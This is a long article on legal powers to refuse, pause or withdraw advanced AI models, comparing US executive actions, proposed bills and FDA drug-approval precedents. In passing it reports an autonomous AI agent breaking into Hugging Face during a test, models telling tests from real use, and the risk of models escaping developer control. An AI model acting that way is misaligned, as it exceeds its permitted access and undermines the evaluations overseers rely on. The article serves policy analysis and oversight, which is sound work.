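# Legal powers to refuse, pause or withdraw advanced AI systems

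## What it means to stop an AI system by law

A stop order is a binding official act that prevents, suspends or ends the training or use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Governments have held comparable powers over medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades. They hold few such powers over AI, and in the United States these mostly rest on statutes that Congress passed for other purposes. In June 2026, the US government used one of these statutes, the law on export controls, to halt foreign use of Mythos and Fable, two models made by Anthropic. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) assessed the order that month.

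The models at issue are mostly frontier models, meaning general AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They can do so many kinds of tasks that nobody can list in advance all the harm they might cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, calls the resulting problem for officials an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their measures may fail or do damage, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave the public exposed.

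### From training to release

What an official can stop depends on how far along the model is. Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text, images or other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer then refines the model in post-training, which takes less computing power but a lot of human labour.

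An official who wants to halt a large training run has some weeks to do so, and can address the order to the developer or to the firm that rents out the chips. Once the run has finished, a ban on further training has much less effect, because the developer still has the trained weights.

Next, the developer's own staff use the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define this internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some may never be deployed any other way. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

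Whether the law reaches this stage often depends on wording. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, excludes from its definition of "general-purpose AI model" any model that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. But Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Officials also cannot stop a model that no outsider knows about. The periodic reports that Charnock and colleagues discuss, under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, should reduce this problem somewhat.

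Public release takes two main forms, and which one is used matters more for stop orders than anything else about the model. With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's servers, and customers reach it through a website or an interface that lets their own software send it requests. The provider can switch the model off, so a stop order works, though it also cuts off every business that has built a product on the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and a stop order fully works only before publication. After that, an order can forbid the developer to publish the next version or require a website to take the files down, but copies already on other people's machines can keep running.

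### The kinds of stop order

A refusal is a decision not to allow a system's release. Officials can refuse only under some form of licensing, where the developer needs their permission before releasing the system. A suspension is a temporary halt to a system already in use, with conditions for its return.

Withdrawal and recall also concern systems that have already been released. Withdrawal ends further supply. Recall goes further by taking the product back from the people who have it or disabling it for them. The European Commission's text defines recall to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system, so the provider of a hosted model can recall it without anything being physically returned. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

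A remedy comes after the harm and is usually money. Sometimes it is model deletion, an order to destroy a model because of how the company built it. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of US law from a legal research institute, mentions several settlements in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made companies delete models developed with illegally collected data. The prospect of a remedy may make a developer more careful, but the remedy itself comes too late to prevent the first injury.

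These categories overlap in practice. A suspension with no end date and no stated conditions for return is hard to tell from a withdrawal, at least for the developer.

### The eight parts of a stop power

Two laws can both let the state "shut down" a model and have almost nothing else in common, so it helps to divide each power into the same eight parts. Three proposals from late 2026, none of them law, serve as examples. The fullest is a California state report of 16 November, summarised in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) sets out its terms. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington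 block?* (2026).

1. Who decides. The Kill Switch bill would give the decision to the Department of Homeland Security, after it consults the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Anthropic's draft would give it to a judge in Washington, DC.
2. Trigger, the event or danger that opens the power. In California's proposal this is an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans lose control of the model. Anthropic's draft would require an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.
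3. Standard of proof, or how sure the decision-maker has to be that the trigger has occurred. California's officials would need "compelling evidence".
4. Scope, meaning which models, companies and activities the order can reach. The Kill Switch bill would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others.
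5. Speed, how soon the order binds. California's would bind immediately.
6. Duration. An order may run for a fixed term or until somebody lifts it. California's officials would have to rescind theirs once the imminent danger had passed.
7. Review: who can overturn the order, and whether it stays in force while they consider it. In California developers could go to court and seek a temporary injunction, but the order would hold until a judge intervened.
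8. Conditions for return, or what has to change before the model can come back. If the weights are the same as on the day of the order, then something else has to be different, such as a new safeguard or new evidence.

Drafters can get seven of these right and still leave a gap in what the law covers. The sponsors of the Kill Switch bill introduced it two days after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would probably not have covered that breach, because it applies only to incidents outside structured testing and only to systems that a company offers to third parties. The breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast notes.

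The scope of an order also depends on whether it names a model or a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface and other software. An order that names only the system may leave the same model running in someone else's product.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the model causes serious harm if nobody stops it, L the size of the loss, and C the cost of delay: the income, research and useful work that people forgo while the model is off. A halt is worthwhile when

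p × L > C.

The left side is the expected loss that the halt prevents. Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold probability, C/L, above which stopping is the better choice. (The AI Act's own definition of risk combines the same two quantities, the probability of harm and its severity.)

If a delay costs $100 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion, a halt is worth its cost when the probability of disaster is above 1% ($100 million divided by $10 billion). At a probability of 3%, the expected loss is $300 million, three times the cost of the delay. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $50 million, so the halt costs twice what it saves.

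If the halt would prevent only half of the expected harm, perhaps because a rival offers a similar model, the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the minimum in Anthropic's draft, the same $100 million delay is worth its cost only when the risk exceeds 10%. A law that let officials act only when disaster was more likely than not would set the threshold at 50%, which makes sense only if delay costs half as much as the disaster, here $5 billion. The standard of proof can still sensibly be "more likely than not", provided that the state has to prove that the risk exceeds 1%, not that the catastrophe will happen.

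The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million. Many people would pay more than $100 million to avoid that risk, especially if the harm were irreversible, and for them the threshold should be lower. Estimating p is the harder problem. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the world, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. For a new frontier model, an honest estimate of p may well be a wide range that extends both above and below the threshold.

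### Who has to prove what

In such cases the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. That party must persuade the decision-maker, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. For formal hearings before US federal agencies, the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) places the burden on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, places it on "the applicant or the proponent of an order". A company that wants a reactor licence must therefore make its case, and so must anyone who wants an order against the company.

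In the earlier example, with its threshold of 1%, suppose that after all the testing the decision-maker finds two estimates of p equally believable, 0.2% and 5%. The evidence is even, so the outcome for the same model depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a licence, the developer has to show that the risk is below 1% and can't, so the model stays off the market. Under a withdrawal power, the state has to show that the risk is above 1% and can't, so the model stays on the market.

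Neither arrangement reliably gives the result that the p × L rule requires. The two estimates average 2.6%, which makes the expected loss $260 million, while delay costs $100 million. The model should therefore be stopped, but under the withdrawal power it keeps running. If the higher estimate were 1.2% instead, the average would be 0.7% and the expected loss $70 million. The model should then go ahead, but under the licence it would still be blocked.

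One argument for requiring a licence is that the developer has the evidence. It built the model, ran the tests and knows how its own staff use it, and it has good reason to hand that material over if it needs permission. The argument against is that licensing delays every applicant, including the makers of harmless models. With the figures above, a licensing office could hold up 98 harmless models for each one that would have caused the disaster and still do slightly more good than harm. That would no longer be true if disasters were rarer or smaller than those figures assume.

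US politicians have not settled whether advanced AI models should need approval in advance. According to AEI's *A new AI model just changed the cybersecurity game. Washington wasn't ready*, the idea surfaced in Washington in May 2026 that AI models which might create vulnerabilities should be released to the public only once "proven safe", like a drug, and the White House chief of staff had backed away from it by that evening. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill remains in committee. The California proposal and Anthropic's draft would both let a model run until there is evidence of imminent danger.

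Legislators can also mix the two. In a case involving the pesticide maker Velsicol (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977), a US appeals court held that Congress had deliberately moved the burden of proof from the government to the company that had registered the pesticide. A company can therefore have to defend a product that is already registered. Immediate orders have a similar effect. Under California's proposal, the state would need compelling evidence, but its order would bind at once, so in a doubtful case the system would stay stopped until a court ruled otherwise.

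### Powers that exist today

LawAI concluded, in a survey that predates 2025, that the US government could not build a full licensing system for frontier AI out of existing laws. Congress has yet to fill the gap. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 1 December, House members were still reworking their frontier AI bills and outside groups were still calling for authority to halt deployment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

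The US government has narrower tools. The quickest is probably the is-informed letter, a Commerce Department notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The chipmaker Nvidia received one in August 2022 that took effect immediately. However, export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can already download, so they largely exclude published open weights. Europe has a newer power made for this purpose. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

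| Power | What it allows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | European Commission |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department can require a licence for an export, by letter to a single company | LawAI |
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | After declaring an emergency, the President can block dealings with a foreign party; its reach over model weights is unsettled | LawAI |
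| US Communications Act, section 606(c) | In an emergency the President can close certain electronic devices; whether that includes AI data centres is doubtful | LawAI |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | The FTC can act on unfair or deceptive practices, and has obtained model deletion in settlements | LawAI |
| General US licence for frontier models | None; the Sanders–Casar bill is in committee | Tom's Guide |
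| California emergency halt | None; the state has only a proposal | UA.News |

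## Refusing release before a model is launched

Developers in the United States do not need the government's permission to release a frontier model, so officials cannot stop a launch by withholding it. Yet on 26 June 2026 OpenAI restricted the launch of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models just over three weeks earlier, but it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

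### What Executive Order 14409 set up

An executive order instructs federal agencies. It cannot impose new duties or penalties on companies unless a statute already gives the President that power, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, therefore assigns tasks to agencies and makes participation voluntary for developers. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has four steps.

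1. Testing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret standard tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. Designation. The NSA's director decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
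3. Access. The developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. Choice of partners. The developer and the government together select the organisations that get early access.

The 30 days end before the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access. Only cyber capabilities count under the order, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

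Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause, standard in executive orders, prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not sue under it.

Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models both before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order added a secret threshold, a leading role for an intelligence agency and a government say in who gets the model first. The Research Service also notes that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too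 narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

### From 90 days to 30, and a framework nobody published

A draft of the order in May gave the government 90 days. Trump abandoned that draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and the version he signed in June gave it 30. The reason for the change is less certain. Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026) cites the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that officials feared falling behind China. This account is second-hand, but it fits the order's opening section, which promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

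The length of a review matters commercially. If a model keeps its lead over rivals for six months, a 90-day review uses up half of that time and a 30-day review uses up a sixth, unless the review can run alongside the developer's own final tests.

The agencies then had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. In late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model, how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary (Hess 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains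 hidden*). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the government's hacking tests would show adversaries what it considers dangerous and let developers train their models to pass. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is sensible in principle, but points out that export-control rules solved a similar problem long ago. They published the key length at which encryption software came under control, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Companies could therefore look up whether the rule applied to them, which developers not included in the discussions cannot do under the 2026 framework.

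According to De Mooy, days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

### How a request held back GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took both out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had shown officials its launch plans and the models' capabilities. At their request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements. It also cites an Axios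 report of 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

All this happened before the framework existed. No agency published a finding about GPT-5.6, a deadline or a route of appeal, and outsiders could not tell what had changed between 26 June and 8 July. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations on the early-access list by early August, and the government had published no criteria for joining it. A place on such a list is valuable because a bank or hospital can start repairing its software weeks before attackers get the same tool.

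De Mooy's remedy is a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model by default. Officials who want more time would have to name the statute that allows it and give their reasons in writing. The request would no longer be open-ended, so a company could plan around it, and the government would have to find out whether it has the legal power to stop the launch.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

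The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the administration now sets the standards, chooses who sees a model early and decides when the public may have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. The White House says its executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity is voluntary. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The law firm Ropes & Gray subtitled its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications".

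The disagreement is over what happens to a company that refuses the request. If nothing happens, compliance is voluntary. The Center thinks the export controls on Anthropic showed what happens to a company that refuses, and that every other developer understood this.

A threat of that kind does not have to be very likely to work. OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance, while Anthropic's models were offline for 19, by De Mooy's count. If a day of shutdown costs a company as much as a day of waiting, it should agree to a 12-day wait whenever it thinks refusing carries more than about a 63% chance of a 19-day shutdown (12 divided by 19). If each day of shutdown costs four times as much, because paying customers already depend on the model, the threshold falls to about 16%. OpenAI could not have known these lengths in June, but it could see that an outage would be expensive.

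The Center's argument is weakest on motive. The Center describes the export controls as punishment, but concedes that they may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If Commerce acted because it thought the models were dangerous, OpenAI had less to fear from refusing, provided its own model was safe. There is some evidence of bad faith towards Anthropic, though it concerns a different department and a different power. A federal judge in California ruled that the Defense Department had named the company a "supply chain risk" in retaliation for its public criticism during contract negotiations, and that no credible threat lay behind the decision (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*).

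The scheme probably works like a licence for a company in OpenAI's position, which sells hosted access to a model that officials already worry about. It is much weaker against a developer who publishes open weights, because that developer can upload the files without asking permission, and export controls barely apply to weights once they are public. A real licensing regime would at least make an unlicensed upload unlawful. It would normally also include published criteria and an appeal, which the present scheme lacks.

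Later agreements have not changed the legal position. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a pledge on internal oversight in September. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The statement, as quoted in the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), mentions no power to refuse a release if an auditor finds a problem.

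### China's legal gate

China does impose requirements before launch, through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies to any service for the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing is more than a notification, because companies generally wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch, and the regulator can have an unfiled service taken down.

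The Chinese rule is stricter in law than anything in the United States, but it has a different aim. Much of the assessment concerns what the model says, including whether its answers respect the state's "core socialist values". A model with alarming hacking skills might pass if its answers were politically acceptable. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover the kind of internal use that worries many safety researchers.

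Australia may become another case. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate protections that apply to all frontier AI companies wishing to operate there, and create a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft legislation yet. The announced duties do not settle whether a poor evaluation result could keep a model off the market.

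### State laws that dropped their bans

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or help to cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would have had to judge that risk themselves, with no official approving releases in advance, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who judged it badly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost and might have missed smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

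New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with lawmakers that removed the prohibition. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A developer can meet these duties and still release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, as long as it follows its framework and describes the danger accurately.

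The other state laws are similar. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. Illinois SB 315 adds independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Connecticut requires only whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead have let developers volunteer for certification by private bodies in return for some protection from lawsuits, without forbidding anything.

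Two legislatures have voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, but neither ban became law, and only disclosure requirements remain. A published framework or incident report could still give officials the evidence they need for a stop order, but the power to issue one has to come from elsewhere.

### Federal proposals for a power to block

Several bills in Congress would create such a power, or part of one. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer who cooperated and got bad results could still deploy the system, unless Congress later added a rule against it. The Sanders–Casar bill would require authorisation, which is closer to how drug approval works.

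Two more proposals came out the week of Executive Order 14409. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft covered transparency, cybersecurity and the workforce, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). OpenAI published a blueprint that would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main evaluator of frontier models and replace state laws with a federal one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the blueprint, the center would have had no power to block a release.

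Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for that power a week later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. If the tests indicated unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter" deployment. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.

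Amodei would guard against abuse mainly by limiting officials to the four dangers, so that they could not hold up a model because they disliked its politics. He also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but does not specify in the essay what form it should take. The accompanying framework, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic said the blocking power would go beyond both current law and the proposals then before Congress.

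On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the larger draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. Developers would not need permission to launch a model, but the Secretary could stop one before its launch, including a model the company meant to use only internally.

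The power has two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment that a catastrophe is imminent. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger left no time. The Secretary could then issue a 90-day order after making a written finding that states its factual basis, and could renew the order on fresh findings. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid one by lightly retraining the model and renaming it.

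The draft bill Anthropic circulated in October resembles the FRONTIER Act in many places, as the summary in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) shows.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, DC, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Dangers that count | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without real human oversight; a model evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; a model escaping its developer's control |
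| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them; they refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours | They register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Other federal agencies | Cannot restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk | Cannot suspend a model |

Anthropic's draft is narrower than the proposal Amodei made in June. It no longer lists automated AI research among the dangers that can justify a halt, and it replaces the standard of "unacceptable" risk with an imminent threat of casualties or damage above fixed thresholds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft sensible but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (UA.News' *Anthropic circulates AI bill among US lawmakers*). Companies could pay their evaluators directly, provided the fee did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly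 pitches draft bill*. Evaluators who hoped for repeat business would still have some reason to be lenient.

Both texts would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, acknowledges that the act's preemption clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would lose much of the AI law they have passed, and the federal government would gain an emergency power that no state has.

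The FRONTIER Act has two gaps that its sponsors may not have intended. First, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets officials raise that figure by regulation but not lower it. De Mooy points out that developers can structure training to stay under a computing threshold, and that better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation. A model with dangerous skills but below the threshold could therefore stay outside the Act until Congress amended it. Second, the clause that makes section 8 the only route for federal action covers only measures based wholly or in substantial part on imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration could try to justify an export-control order on another ground, such as keeping a capable model away from foreign users, and argue that the clause did not apply.

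The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending.

### The case against licensing

The most familiar objection is delay, and Amodei accepts part of it. He grants that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that rules written before anyone understands a danger may burden developers while missing the real risk. He therefore supported only transparency laws until 2026. He now argues that the dangers are specific enough to test for, at least in cybersecurity. Tests for loss of control are much less settled, and a regulator that relied on them to license models would either approve nearly every model or delay some for reasons nobody could defend.

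A US licensing requirement also would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing comparable weights. If one is likely to do so, refusing to license an American model prevents less harm.

Critics also worry that licensing would protect companies that are already ahead. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. A company with thousands of staff can absorb audits and a month's wait more easily than a new rival can. Drafters can reduce this problem by exempting smaller firms. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must retain an outside evaluator, though an emergency order could apply to anyone who trains a frontier model.

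The White House framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it has any such protection. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read it and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A start-up cannot design a model to meet a standard it has never seen. A published licence with exemptions would therefore meet this objection better than the current framework does.

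Political use is harder to deal with. Officials who can refuse release can use that power to reward friends, and can do so quietly by taking longer to review one company's model than another's. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or one that holds back a model while clearing one from a competitor in which the President's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the court ruling on the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic makes them somewhat more plausible.

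The Center nevertheless wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It objects to discretion exercised in secret. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this objection by requiring the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and send every order to Congress within three days. Anthropic's draft would require a judge to agree before anything is stopped.

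Prior approval by a judge takes time, which is a serious drawback once a publicly available model is doing damage. Before release, the delay is less harmful because customers do not yet have the model and the developer can usually keep it in-house while the court hears the evidence. The exception is a model that is already dangerous inside the company, as OpenAI's was when it broke into Hugging Face during a test.

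## How drug regulators refuse, pause and withdraw medicines

The U.S. Code's *§ 355. New drugs* forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medicines regulator, has approved it. The FDA can also stop a drug while it is still in trials or after it has been on sale for years, though it can act much faster during trials.

### Holding a trial

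Before testing a drug on people, a company files an application containing its laboratory and animal results and its trial plan. The application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA objects, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one under way. It sends hundreds of hold letters a year.

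According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the FDA can put a first-stage trial on hold if it would expose people to an "unreasonable and significant risk" of illness or injury, if the doctors running it are unqualified, or if the brochure given to those doctors is misleading. The FDA does not have to show that the drug is dangerous, because it can also put a trial on hold if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. In later stages, it can also do so if the trial's design could not answer its research question.

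The head of the FDA's reviewing division usually decides whether to impose a hold and can give the order by telephone. Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the company. Once a hold is in force, no new patients may receive the drug, and those already taking it normally stop. The FDA has 30 days to explain the hold in writing. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has another 30 days to review the response. Even a company that replies the day it receives the explanation may therefore wait 60 days. A hold has no maximum length, and the trial can resume only when the FDA allows it.

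Under eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*, if the FDA terminates the application, the company must end every trial under it and recall or otherwise dispose of unused supplies.

### Thalidomide and the approval requirement

The FDA had weaker powers in September 1960, when the William S. Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Merrell gave up its application the following March.

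When Kelsey first delayed thalidomide's approval, she did not know that it caused birth defects. She did not need to know, because Merrell had to satisfy her that the drug was safe and could not do so. But she could block only sales. Merrell had meanwhile given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed research, and 17 children were born in the United States with defects from the drug.

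In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, gave the FDA control over trials, and required companies to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. The FDA can now refuse a drug without finding anything wrong with its effects. In August 2026 it turned down a cancer treatment from ITM Isotope Technologies because of manufacturing problems, although it had no clinical or safety concerns (Craven, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

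### Phenformin and the meaning of "imminent"

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA normally has to notify the company and offer it a hearing before withdrawing approval. Under an exception added by the 1962 amendments, the health secretary may suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards if he or she finds "an imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary may not delegate this power, according to the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), which reproduces the drug statute as later amended.

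No secretary used this power until 25 July 1977, when Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause a potentially fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep it available. In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), the District Court for the District of Columbia set out the estimates behind his order. They put the rate at between 0.25 and 4 cases of the condition per 1,000 users a year, about half of them fatal, or between 4 and 60 deaths a month. Ordinary withdrawal could take another six to twelve months, during which between 10 and 700 people might die.

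The top of that range is 70 times the bottom, yet the court refused to block the order. The order was easier to defend because even the low estimate meant deaths, and most patients could turn to diet or insulin. The court thought a hazard was "imminent" if serious harm was likely during the time an ordinary withdrawal would take, and rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the word meant a crisis. Under that test, a slower ordinary procedure makes it easier to call a hazard imminent. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill also depend on imminent danger, but neither sets up a slower procedure for comparison, so a judge might read "imminent" more narrowly there.

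The suspension took time. Califano acted 94 days after a consumer group petitioned him and nine months after the FDA's advisers had unanimously recommended removing the drug. He then allowed 90 more days for general sales to end, so that patients could change treatment, and arranged limited supplies for the few who still needed it. At the estimated death rate, the drug could have killed between 12 and 180 people in those 90 days if use did not fall.

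### Makena's twelve years on the market

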